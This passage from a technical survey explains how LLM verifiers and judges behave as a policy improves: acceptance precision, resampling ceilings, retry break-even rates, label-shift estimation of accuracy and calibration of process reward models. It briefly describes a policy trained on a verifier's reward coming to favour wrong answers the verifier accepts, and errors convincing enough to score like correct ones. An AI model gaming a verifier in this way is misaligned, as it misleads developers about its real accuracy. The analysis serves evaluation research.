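Zhou and colleagues saw one verifier's TNR drop from 0.68 on a weak generator's maths errors to 0.17 on a strong one's. At c = 90% and with an assumed TPR of 0.95, a drop of that size cuts acceptance precision from 96.4% to 91.2%. The gain over the policy's own accuracy falls from 6.4 points to 1.2, and the relative reduction in the error rate falls from 64% to 12%. The relative reduction is therefore a better warning sign than precision. If the policy improves while the TPR and FPR stay fixed, this reduction can only rise, so a fall means that the TPR or FPR has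 changed.

Lu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend when comparing benchmarks. Having one model judge another's answers produced larger gains on benchmarks where the policies were more accurate. But those benchmarks have different questions, and verifiers were more accurate on them too. Gains were also larger in maths and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. When a policy improves on a fixed set of questions, those questions don't become easier to verify.

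The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, and more accurate models gained no more from this than weaker ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models already check their work as they answer. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that the checks caught errors. If the checks did work, the remaining errors are mostly ones the model can't spot, and asking it to look again will catch few of them.

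### A ceiling on resampling

Acceptance precision limits what resampling can achieve, however many attempts the policy gets. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this point in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by sampling enough. They used the unit tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems, as verifiers instead of models. A unit test runs the program on an example input and checks the output. They then used larger sets of hidden tests to determine which of the passing programs were correct.

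The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. As a result, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that pass only because the tests are incomplete.

The base rate could explain at least part of this trend. They plot acceptance precision, which rises with the share of correct outputs even if the tests catch the same fraction of every model's errors. The result is therefore compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept a larger fraction of a strong model's errors.

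Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval also shows a weakness in the gain formula. In this simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy and the policy solves them 87% of the time, and the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy is 55.9%, and acceptance precision over the whole pool of programs is 83.5%, so the formula gives a gain of 27.6 points.

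Resampling, however, returns one accepted program per task rather than drawing from that pool. These programs are correct 96.4% of the time on easy tasks and 37.4% on hard ones. The average is 71.6%, a gain of only 15.7 points. Most of the accepted programs in the pool come from easy tasks, but when the system has to answer every task, each hard task counts as much as each easy one. The formula overstates the gain whenever tasks differ in difficulty and the verifier has the same TPR and FPR on all of them, with TPR above FPR. In the extreme case, a policy that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest gains nothing from resampling.

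Unit tests only pass or fail a program, but a verifier that gives scores lets the developer require a higher score and generate more attempts to reach it. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out the limits of this approach in *ROC-n-reroll*, using the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold.

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance, TPR ÷ FPR, depends on the threshold. Suppose c = 50% on some question. At a threshold with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, accepted answers are correct 81.8% of the time, and it takes about 1.8 attempts to get one. A stricter threshold might have a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.01, which would make accepted answers correct 96.8% of the time but require about 6.5 attempts for each. If the stricter threshold's FPR were instead 0.067, the ratio would still be about 4.5, and the extra attempts would not make accepted answers more accurate.

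As the threshold rises, the ratio approaches the slope of the ROC curve near the origin. Dorner and colleagues show that this slope determines the accuracy with unlimited computation. The same limit applies to best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score, although resampling does better for a fixed amount of computation. They also show that developers generally can't predict accuracy with a lot of computation from accuracy with a little. In the example, the developer can't tell from the looser threshold which of the two stricter ones they will get. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500 confirmed both findings.

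For an improving policy, the ceiling therefore depends on the few wrong answers with the highest scores. If the new errors are coherent arguments that the verifier scores near the top, the ceiling can drop a lot while the AUC hardly changes. The odds correction can't restore the ceiling, because it leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

With only a few attempts, the ceiling may not matter. Iyengar compares a real verifier with one that has the same TPR but never accepts a wrong answer, and proves that their success rates after N attempts differ by at most N times the average FPR. With an FPR of 1%, the real verifier loses at most 5 points over five attempts. For the pool of judges that accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, the bound exceeds 100 points at two attempts, so it guarantees nothing. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the account by combining the ROC curve with the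 policy's coverage, roughly how well its samples cover the good answers, to find the exact loss of a sampling method.

### When accepted errors are costly

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. Stroebl and colleagues also consider the case where a wrong answer is worse, for example because a bug in accepted code opens a security hole. A correct program then scores 1, an accepted wrong one scores below 0, and giving up scores 0.

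Under these rules, more attempts can do harm even if computation is ignored. The verifier accepts programs for most easy tasks early on, so after a few rejections the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where most accepted programs are wrong. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, it is best to stop after two attempts if the penalty for accepting a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one. It is best to stop after one if the penalty is twice the reward, and to make no attempts if it is ten times the reward. Experiments with real samples from Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models gave similar results. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was never more than five.

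A small gain in accuracy can also matter when errors are very harmful. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores −20. A policy with c = 90% and no verifier averages −1.1 per answer, so it would be better not to use it. Adding the verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.68 raises accuracy among accepted answers by 6.4 points, which brings their average score to 0.24. If the TNR falls to 0.17, the average drops to −0.86. A verifier can therefore be worth using even when the policy is already good, but this depends heavily on its TNR on the current policy's errors.

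### Rounds of self-improvement

A developer can also use accepted answers as training data. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with models that judge their own answers or one another's. Their measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of a policy's answers after filtering minus the accuracy before. They compute it for each question and then average, so it doesn't have the pooling problem. For each question they sampled 128 answers and one verdict per answer.

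The first experiment held the verifier fixed and varied the policy. The table gives the gap on GSM8K, in points, with Qwen2 models scoring answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Gap with 0.5B verifier | Gap with 7B verifier | Gap with 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.6 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.1 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | −1.4 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | −3.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Every column falls as the policy gets larger. Song and colleagues attribute this to errors that are harder to detect, but a rising correct share would also shrink the gap. The first column is more informative because it turns negative, meaning that filtering made the answers worse. The gain is negative only if the TPR is below the FPR, so a higher correct share can't make it negative on a question where the verifier still accepts correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones.

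Even this doesn't prove that the errors changed. A question contributes to the gap only if the policy sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. The questions that meet this condition for the 72B policy are probably harder than those that meet it for the 0.5B policy, and the small verifier may have been bad at the harder ones all along.

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen1.5 models over several rounds on answers the models themselves had accepted. The gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. This took only one round when the 7B model scored answers by the probability of "Correct" instead of giving a reasoned verdict.

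A collapse this quick can happen even if the verifier gets no worse. If training reproduced the accepted answers exactly, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer to a question by TPR ÷ FPR. This factor is 4.5 for the usual example verifier, so a question with c = 50% would go to 81.8%, then 95.3%, then 98.9%. The gain still available would fall from 31.8 points to 13.5, 3.6 and 0.8. On a question where the verifier accepts wrong answers more readily than correct ones, the same process would eliminate the correct answers. In either case, the policy ends up giving only correct answers or only wrong ones, so the verifier has nothing to select between.

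The experiments show signs of both. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to get at least one of many attempts right. Song and colleagues think the models may have failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions. The zero gap therefore doesn't mean the policy had stopped making errors. The model judging the answers also changed from round to round, so the experiment can't show how much of the collapse came from the verifier.

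### Retrying rejected answers

A second attempt differs from resampling because the new answer may be worse than the old one and nobody checks it. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) measured how often this happens with Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that answered 27.8% of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions correctly on its first attempt.

The detector extracts the equations from a solution and checks them with algebra software. It also looks at signs such as whether the solution uses the numbers in the question and calculates what the question asks for. A classifier trained on labelled solutions combines these signals with the wording of the solution into a probability that the answer is wrong. The AUC on the test questions was 0.741.

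The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, a rejection precision of 87.6%. The model then retried those questions with example solutions chosen for the kind of mistake the detector suspected. The retries repaired 58 of the 473 wrong answers, a repair rate (R) of 12.3%. They also replaced 50 of the 67 correct answers with wrong ones, a damage rate (D) of 74.6%. The net gain was eight correct answers, which is well within chance.

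If the detector flags N answers with rejection precision π, the number of correct answers changes by

N × [π × R − (1 − π) × D]

This is positive only if π is greater than D ÷ (R + D). At the measured rates, the break-even precision is 85.9%, and the detector's precision was only 1.7 points higher. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained about 66 correct answers, and that doubling the repair rate would have gained as many.

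Rejection precision falls as the policy improves, so it can drop below the break-even even if the verifier doesn't change. On Hegde's training questions, R was 16.1% and D was 76.5%, which puts the break-even at 82.6%. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, this means retrying helps only while the policy's accuracy c is below about 63%.

| Correct share | Wrong answers repaired, per 1,000 | Correct answers damaged, per 1,000 | Net change |
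|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 23 | +67 |
| 50% | 64 | 38 | +26 |
| 70% | 39 | 54 | −15 |
| 90% | 13 | 69 | −56 |

The 63% threshold holds only if R and D stay the same, which is unlikely if the improved policy also writes the second answers. A better policy should repair wrong answers more often and damage right ones less often. If a retry is simply a fresh sample from the same policy, going from wrong to right is exactly as likely, over all questions, as going from right to wrong. If the verifier also has the same TPR and FPR on every question, retrying the rejected answers raises accuracy by TPR − FPR times the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of answering a given question correctly. At c = 90% and with equally difficult questions, the example verifier would gain 63 correct answers per 1,000 instead of losing 56.

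So fresh samples help, on average, whenever the verifier's TPR exceeds its FPR, and their break-even precision is the policy's error rate. For Hegde's model that would be 72.2%, much lower than the measured 85.9%. Evidently, either its retries were worse than fresh samples or the flagged questions were unusually hard for it. On 400 development questions, retrying a random selection lost 2.7 points, whereas fresh samples should have broken even. This is some evidence for the first explanation, though a difference that small could be chance. The 63% threshold is therefore most relevant when the second attempt comes from something that doesn't improve with the policy, such as a fixed weaker model or a clumsy correction prompt.

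A change in the types of errors a policy makes could harm retry selection more than the rising share of correct solutions. In 67.1% of the failed first attempts, every equation was true, usually because the model had misread the question or correctly carried out a wrong plan. The detector flagged 12% of the wrong-plan solutions but 18.3% of the correct ones. If a better policy stopped making arithmetic errors but still followed wrong plans, this detector would be worse than random at choosing what to retry.

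Hegde's second check uses the policy itself to catch many of these errors. It turns the solution into a small program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's result with the policy's answer to the changed question. Of the 847 solutions it could test, 31.6% were correct, compared with 60.6% of those where the two results agreed. Disagreement was weaker evidence, since the results also disagreed for 45.5% of the correct solutions, partly because the policy often got the changed question wrong. A stronger policy should cause fewer of these false alarms. But if it applies the same wrong plan to both questions, the results agree and the check supports a wrong answer.

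The developer can also respond to a better policy by flagging fewer answers. On 1,500 training questions, Hegde calculated that retrying the 600 most suspicious answers would gain about 45 correct answers, while retrying all 1,500 would lose about 159. As the share of correct answers rises, retries start to do harm at a higher level of suspicion. To find that level, the developer needs the detector's precision at several thresholds, along with repair and damage rates measured on the new policy.

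## Estimating the share of correct outputs without labels

Corrected scores, precision figures and the expected gain from resampling all depend on c, the share of the current policy's outputs that are correct. Without an answer key, a developer can't count the correct outputs and must estimate c from how often the verifier accepts.

Hospitals have the same problem when a disease becomes more common. In the pneumonia example of Lipton and colleagues, a classifier trained when 0.1% of patients were ill flags 5% of patients in January. Nobody has confirmed the January diagnoses, but the hospital has records of how the classifier did on earlier patients. Suppose it detected 70% of the earlier cases and raised as many false alarms as it missed cases. It then flags only about 0.03% of healthy patients. Nearly all the patients flagged in January are ill, but they make up only 70% of the cases, so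 about 7.1% of patients have pneumonia.

Like the hospital, a developer has no labels once the policy answers users' questions or writes proofs that nobody grades. During training with reference answers, the developer can check every sampled output and find c by counting the correct ones. But that count applies only to the training questions, and a policy that gets 90% of those right may do much worse on users' questions.

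### Working back from the acceptance rate

Lipton and colleagues call their method black-box shift estimation, because it uses only a classifier's outputs and works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. For a verifier, it has three steps:

1. Measure the TPR and FPR on labelled outputs of the old policy, leaving out any that the verifier trained on.
2. Run the verifier on unlabelled outputs of the new policy and record the acceptance rate, a.
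3. Solve for c.

The acceptance rate is a mixture of accepted correct outputs and accepted wrong ones:

a = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR

which gives

c = (a − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The example verifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, accepts 41% of outputs when c, the share of correct outputs, is 30%. If it later accepts 83%, the estimate of c is (0.83 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 90%.

The original method handles any number of labels. It replaces TPR and FPR with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label receives each prediction, and solves a system of linear equations. This gives a weight for each label, equal to its new share divided by its old share. In the example, the weights are 3 for correct outputs and 1/7 for wrong ones. A developer can also use these weights to retrain the verifier.

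The equations have a unique solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible. With two labels, this means TPR and FPR must differ. A verifier that accepts 60% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones accepts 60% of everything, whatever c is. Measuring both rates also requires that the old data contain both correct and wrong outputs.

The same reasoning gives a test for whether c has changed. If the label-shift assumption holds and TPR differs from FPR, the acceptance rate changes if and only if c does. The developer can compare the verifier's old and new outputs with a standard two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. Lipton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits after removing some of the fives from one sample. Without a shift, the test raised false alarms at the expected rate. When half of the fives were missing, it detected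 the shift more often than a leading test that compared the images themselves, and it performed better with better classifiers.

They suggest running the test first if shifts are rare, and correcting only when it finds one, because an unnecessary correction adds noise. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new verdicts, we could detect a change in c of about six percentage points or more from the example verifier's acceptance rate.

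### How large the error can get

The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. Any error in the acceptance rate is divided by J in the estimate of c. The table shows the effect at c = 90% for three verifiers from earlier examples. The last column is the 95% margin of error from 1,000 verdicts if the developer knows the TPR and FPR exactly.

| TPR | FPR | J | Error in c per point of error in a | Margin for c |
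|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.4 points | ±3.3 points |
| 0.931 | 0.507 | 0.42 | 2.4 points | ±4.6 points |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 8.3 points | ±12.5 points |

Some real verifiers have an even lower J. Llama-3.3-70B's was only 0.085 on the olympiad steps that Pandit and colleagues had graded, so each point of error in the acceptance rate would become about 12 points of error in the estimated share of correct outputs. When verdicts are this uninformative, the average score may still differ between correct and wrong outputs. Lipton and colleagues describe a version of the method for such cases that uses scores instead of verdicts.

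In practice, the TPR and FPR are estimates too. Estimating them from 100 labelled correct outputs and 100 labelled wrong ones widens the margin for the first verifier in the table from ±3.3 to ±8.3 points. Labelling 200 of the new policy's outputs instead would give ±4.2 points without a verifier.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the verifier route does better in this comparison, assuming unlimited verdicts and the same number of labels either way. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above roughly 85% at c = 50%, 93% at c = 90% and 98% at c = 98%, so a better policy requires a better verifier. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

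Black-box shift estimation is attractive mainly because it can reuse labels left over from the old policy. If a developer has to collect new labels, Lipton and colleagues recommend labeling equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs when the future share of correct outputs is unknown. Lee and colleagues show that labeling more correct outputs is better once the acceptance rate is known to be high. At c = 90%, most of the uncertainty comes from the true positive rate (TPR).

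### The same formula for LLM judges

Epidemiologists call the two-label formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to 1966. Since 2025, researchers have often proposed the formula for correcting scores from language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both compare it with other estimators.

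Many evaluations report the fraction of answers a judge accepts as if it were the model's accuracy. For the example verifier, this number is too high when c is below 67% and too low when c is above that. It also understates progress, since a 60-point rise in c raises the acceptance rate by only 42 points, from 41% to 83%.

In simulations with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70, Lee and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while intervals around the corrected estimate contained it about 95% of the time. The correction also reduced bias for all six models they tested on Chatbot Arena, although the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the labelled pairs were a random tenth of the same pool as the test pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge's error rates carry over from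 one model to another.

They also compare the Rogan–Gladen formula with other ways of using old labels. The basic form of prediction-powered inference adds the old gap between accuracy and acceptance rate to the new acceptance rate. For the example verifier, the old gap was 30% − 41%, so the estimate is 83% − 11%, or 72%. Another method applies the old precision figures to the new verdicts, which gives 55.5%. The true share is 90%. The first method assumes that the gap stays fixed and the second that the precision figures do, but both change with c. Rogan–Gladen needs only the TPR and FPR to stay the same.

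Researchers do not always check whether a classifier's error rates hold on the data they apply them to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Its classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a labelled set built around AI reviews. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviewers, which the labelled set did not contain. It describes the assumption that the rates carry over as "plausible but untested".

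Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. If the example verifier accepts 92 of 100 outputs, the formula gives 103%. When c is 98%, more than a quarter of 100-verdict samples would give an estimate above 100%. The usual fix is to cap the estimate at 100%. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) instead treats c and the verifier's error rates as unknowns and computes a probability distribution for them, which keeps c between 0 and 100%. If the verifier can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones, the distribution for c stays the same as the prior.

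### Expectation–maximisation

A verdict discards information, since an output scored 0.99 and one scored 0.60 may both count as accepted. The expectation–maximisation (EM) method of Saerens and colleagues (2002) uses the scores themselves. As Alexandari and colleagues set it out, it goes as follows:

1. Start with c equal to the old correct share.
2. Correct the score of every new output for the current c, with the odds correction.
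3. Average the corrected scores and take the result as the new c.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until c stops changing.

The average of calibrated scores is the expected fraction of correct outputs. If the current estimate c is too low, the scores corrected with it average higher than c, and that average becomes c in the next round. The process stops when the average equals c.

A small run can use the example verifier's verdicts as scores. Under the old policy, with c = 30%, an accepted output was correct with probability 65.9% and a rejected one with probability 5.1%. The verifier now accepts 83% of outputs.

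| Round | c at the start | Accepted output correct | Rejected output correct | New c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 65.9% | 5.1% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 84.9% | 13.5% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 72.8% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 95.0% | 34.6% | 84.7% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 96.2% | 41.0% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 97.4% | 51.3% | 89.6% |

The estimate settles at 90%, the same as before, because two scores contain no more information than two verdicts. The first round of EM gives 55.5%, the same result as applying the old precision figures, so applying those figures is equivalent to stopping EM after one step. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood, which EM maximises, is concave, so EM cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

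### Why EM needs calibrated scores

Step 3 uses the scores as probabilities, so wrong scores lead to a wrong estimate of c. Suppose the verifier gives accepted outputs a score of 0.80, although only 65.9% of them are correct, and gives rejected ones 0.05. If EM is then run on the old policy's own outputs, where c is still 30%, its estimate rises to 39.7%, and the policy appears to have improved when it hasn't.

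Alexandari and colleagues offer two remedies. One, which takes little work, is to start EM from the average score on the old outputs, here 35.75%, instead of the counted share. They prove that, given enough data, EM then stays at that value when nothing has shifted, so the estimated change is correctly zero, although the estimated share itself is still wrong.

The better remedy is to fix the scores first. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides the log-odds of every score by one number, chosen to fit a labelled sample. This makes a verifier more or less confident overall, but it can't bring 0.80 down to 0.66 while leaving 0.05 almost where it is. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each label. With two labels, it is the same as Platt scaling, an older method that fits a slope and an intercept:

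new log-odds = A × old log-odds + B

The developer chooses the A and B that maximize the probability of the old outputs' labels. At the best fit, the average score exactly equals the share of labelled outputs that are correct, which removes the kind of bias that made EM's estimate wrong. In the example, A and B can match both groups exactly, and EM then returns the right answer.

### How the estimators compare

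Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with black-box shift estimation and RLLS, a regularised version that damps extreme weights. Both of these alternatives to EM use scores. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under a severe shift, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images.

| Calibration | EM | Black-box | RLLS |
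|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of the other methods. With bias correction, it was about a quarter of theirs, while ordinary temperature scaling hardly helped. EM also did best on eye scans when the healthy share rose from 73% to 90%, which is closer in size to the shifts an improving policy produces. But on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RLLS had a smaller error when the shift was mild and there was plenty of data.

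*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a more recent method that updates c one prediction at a time. The method first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the rest from most to least confident, corrects each for the running count, and adds its more likely label to that count. Finally, it corrects all the predictions again using the resulting shares. On CIFAR-10 with a severe shift, 2,500 labelled images and bias-corrected scores, the method's mean squared error was 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS had the lowest error at 0.0053, compared with 0.0126 for the new method and 0.0141 for EM.

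The incremental method looks risky for verifiers because it relies on the most confident predictions being almost always right. That assumption is reasonable for photographs, but much less so for a policy whose remaining errors are coherent arguments that the verifier scores near the top of its range.

The shifts in all these experiments came from resampling images, which by design kept the distribution of images within each class the same. The experiments therefore show which estimator to use if the label-shift assumption holds, but not whether it holds for a verifier.

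### A share that keeps moving

When a policy is updated regularly, c keeps changing. Lipton and colleagues suggest estimating it over a trailing window of recent outputs, and note that a longer window reduces sampling error but lags further behind the current value. Suppose the example verifier judges 100 outputs a day and c rises by half a percentage point a day. Near c = 90%, a ten-day window has a sampling margin of about ±3.3 points and lags by about 2 points. A forty-day window halves the margin to about ±1.7 points but lags by almost 10 points.

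Lipton and colleagues (2018) and Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) both left the streaming case to future work. The 2026 paper cites a 2023 method for online label shift by Baby and colleagues but does not include it in its comparison. The problem is often easier for policies than for diseases because the developer knows when the model changed. Estimating c separately for each version avoids the lag if each version produces enough outputs and the questions stay similar.

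### Ninety-nine per cent when the truth is ninety

All of these estimates use the TPR and FPR measured on the old policy's outputs. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the FPR in particular will change as the policy changes.

Suppose the example verifier's FPR has risen from 0.20 to 0.83, as high as Qwen2.5-72B's on a strong generator's maths errors, by the time the policy reaches c = 90%. The TPR is still 0.90. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 810 of the 900 correct ones and 83 of the 100 wrong ones, which makes an acceptance rate of 89.3%. A developer who still uses the old FPR calculates

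c = (0.893 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 99%

and reports one error in a hundred where there are ten. The raw acceptance rate, 89.3%, would have been much closer, though only by luck.

If only the FPR changes, the formula reports a fixed fraction of the true errors:

(TPR − new FPR) ÷ (TPR − old FPR)

Here that ratio is 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or a tenth, whatever c is. At c = 50%, a developer using the same verifier would report that 95% of outputs are correct. If the new FPR exceeds the TPR, the estimate goes above 100% and the developer can tell that something is wrong, but otherwise the estimate looks plausible.

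The estimated accuracy can rise even when the policy doesn't improve. If c stays at 30% while the FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the acceptance rate goes from 41% to 62%, and the formula's estimate of accuracy doubles to 60%. This could easily happen when the verifier supplies the reward, because training then favours wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The two-sample test would also detect a change, but would treat it as a change in c.

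More verdicts give a more precise acceptance rate, but they don't determine the share of correct outputs, c, because the acceptance rate gives only one equation with three unknowns (c, the TPR and the FPR). Even with the TPR fixed at 0.90, an acceptance rate of 89.3% fits c = 99% with an FPR of 0.20, c = 95% with an FPR of 0.76, c = 90% with an FPR of 0.83, and c = 50% with an FPR of 0.886.

The verifier's scores can partly test the label shift assumption. Under label shift, the distribution of new scores must be a mixture of the old score distributions for correct and wrong outputs. If no such mixture can produce the new scores, the assumption has failed. Lipton and colleagues propose testing this by reweighting the old data with the estimated weights and comparing it with the new data.

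But this check misses the most worrying errors. Suppose that nine tenths of the new policy's errors are so convincing that their scores are distributed like those of correct outputs, and the other tenth score like the old errors. The FPR is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83. By their scores, 99% of the outputs look correct and 1% look wrong. The scores fit the mixture perfectly, and EM with well-calibrated scores will also estimate that 99% of the outputs are correct. Comparing the texts themselves might reveal a difference, but a change of style alone is weak evidence about the verifier's error rates.

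### What labels from the new policy add

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates can give very inaccurate estimates on real data. It compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using two language models as judges. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

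| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates made the better model look 33 points worse (95% interval −49.3 to −19.4). With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimate was −21.8. These errors arose because J differed between the two models. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. The method underrated the better model here but overrated it in the invented example, so a developer can't assume that the error always favors the newer policy.

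Measuring the error rates used in the Rogan–Gladen correction separately removed the false confidence, but J was so close to zero that the interval for biology ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++, a refined form of prediction-powered inference, got the direction right but overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting both models' J values and their difference before reusing any error rates. A clear difference rules out sharing the rates, but sharing can still be unsafe without one. In maths, the measured difference was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma a clear deficit that didn't exist. The check also requires labelled outputs from the new model, and reuse was supposed to avoid that labelling.

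Labelling a small random sample is enough to show that the 99% estimate is wrong. If it were right, 100 labelled outputs would contain about one error. With c at 90%, they contain ten on average, and the chance of finding no more than one is about 0.03%. The sample also gives an estimate of c to within about 6 points that doesn't depend on the verifier.

PPI++ can then use the verdicts to make that estimate more precise. It starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and adjusts it if the verifier accepts a larger or smaller share of all outputs than of the sample. The more informative the verdicts are, the more weight they get in the adjustment. With unlimited verdicts from the example verifier and an FPR of 0.20, 100 labels give an estimate about as precise as 145 labels would alone. With an FPR of 0.83, PPI++ gives the verdicts almost no weight, so the estimate is about as precise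 as one from the 100 labels alone, and the verifier doesn't damage it as it did in the formula.

Updating the FPR takes far more labels, because only wrong outputs count towards it. A random sample of 100 outputs at c = 90% contains about ten wrong ones, which is only enough to estimate an FPR of 0.83 to within about ±0.23. To find 100 wrong outputs, the developer would have to label about 1,000 outputs at c = 90% and about 5,000 at c = 98%.

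## Recalibrating verifier scores for a new policy

Even with a correct estimate of c, the odds correction works only if the old scores were calibrated and the score distributions for correct and wrong outputs haven't changed. Researchers have measured how far scores are off for particular policies, both in scoring partial solutions and when a judge supplies the reward while a policy trains.

### Scores for partial solutions

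A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, often before the policy has finished it, so a developer can decide which attempts to continue. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025) interpret this score as the probability that a given policy will reach the correct answer from that point.

When a process reward model's score estimates the chance that a policy will finish a partial solution correctly, the right score depends on the policy. If a partial solution has set up an integral correctly, a weak policy might reach the right answer 20% of the time and a strong one 90%. The model's input includes the question and the steps but not which policy will continue, so its score can't be right for both.

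A finished answer is right or wrong regardless of which policy wrote it, but the probability that a partial solution leads to a correct answer depends on the policy that completes it. A better policy changes that probability, and no single formula describes the change. Suppose the old policy correctly finishes each of two partial solutions half the time. It fails on one because of arithmetic errors and on the other because it often misses a clever idea. If training fixes only the arithmetic, the first probability might rise to 95% while the second stays at 50%. A correction based only on the old score of 0.5 would give both the same new score.

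Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model, with six policies. They had each policy continue many times from each partial solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. The reward model's scores were usually higher than these success rates, especially for weak policies and hard problems.

To recalibrate the model, they collected the same kind of data on 500 questions from the MATH training set. They replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and trained it on this data. The table shows expected calibration error before and after recalibration, next to each policy's single-attempt accuracy. AIME problems are much harder than those in MATH-500.

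| Policy | MATH-500 accuracy | Before | After | AIME accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |
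| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |

On MATH-500, the error before recalibration mostly shrinks as accuracy rises, as we would expect if the scores are too high regardless of which policy completes the solution. On AIME, the error is largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the most accurate policy there. The process reward model apparently gives that policy's partial solutions high scores even though most of them fail.

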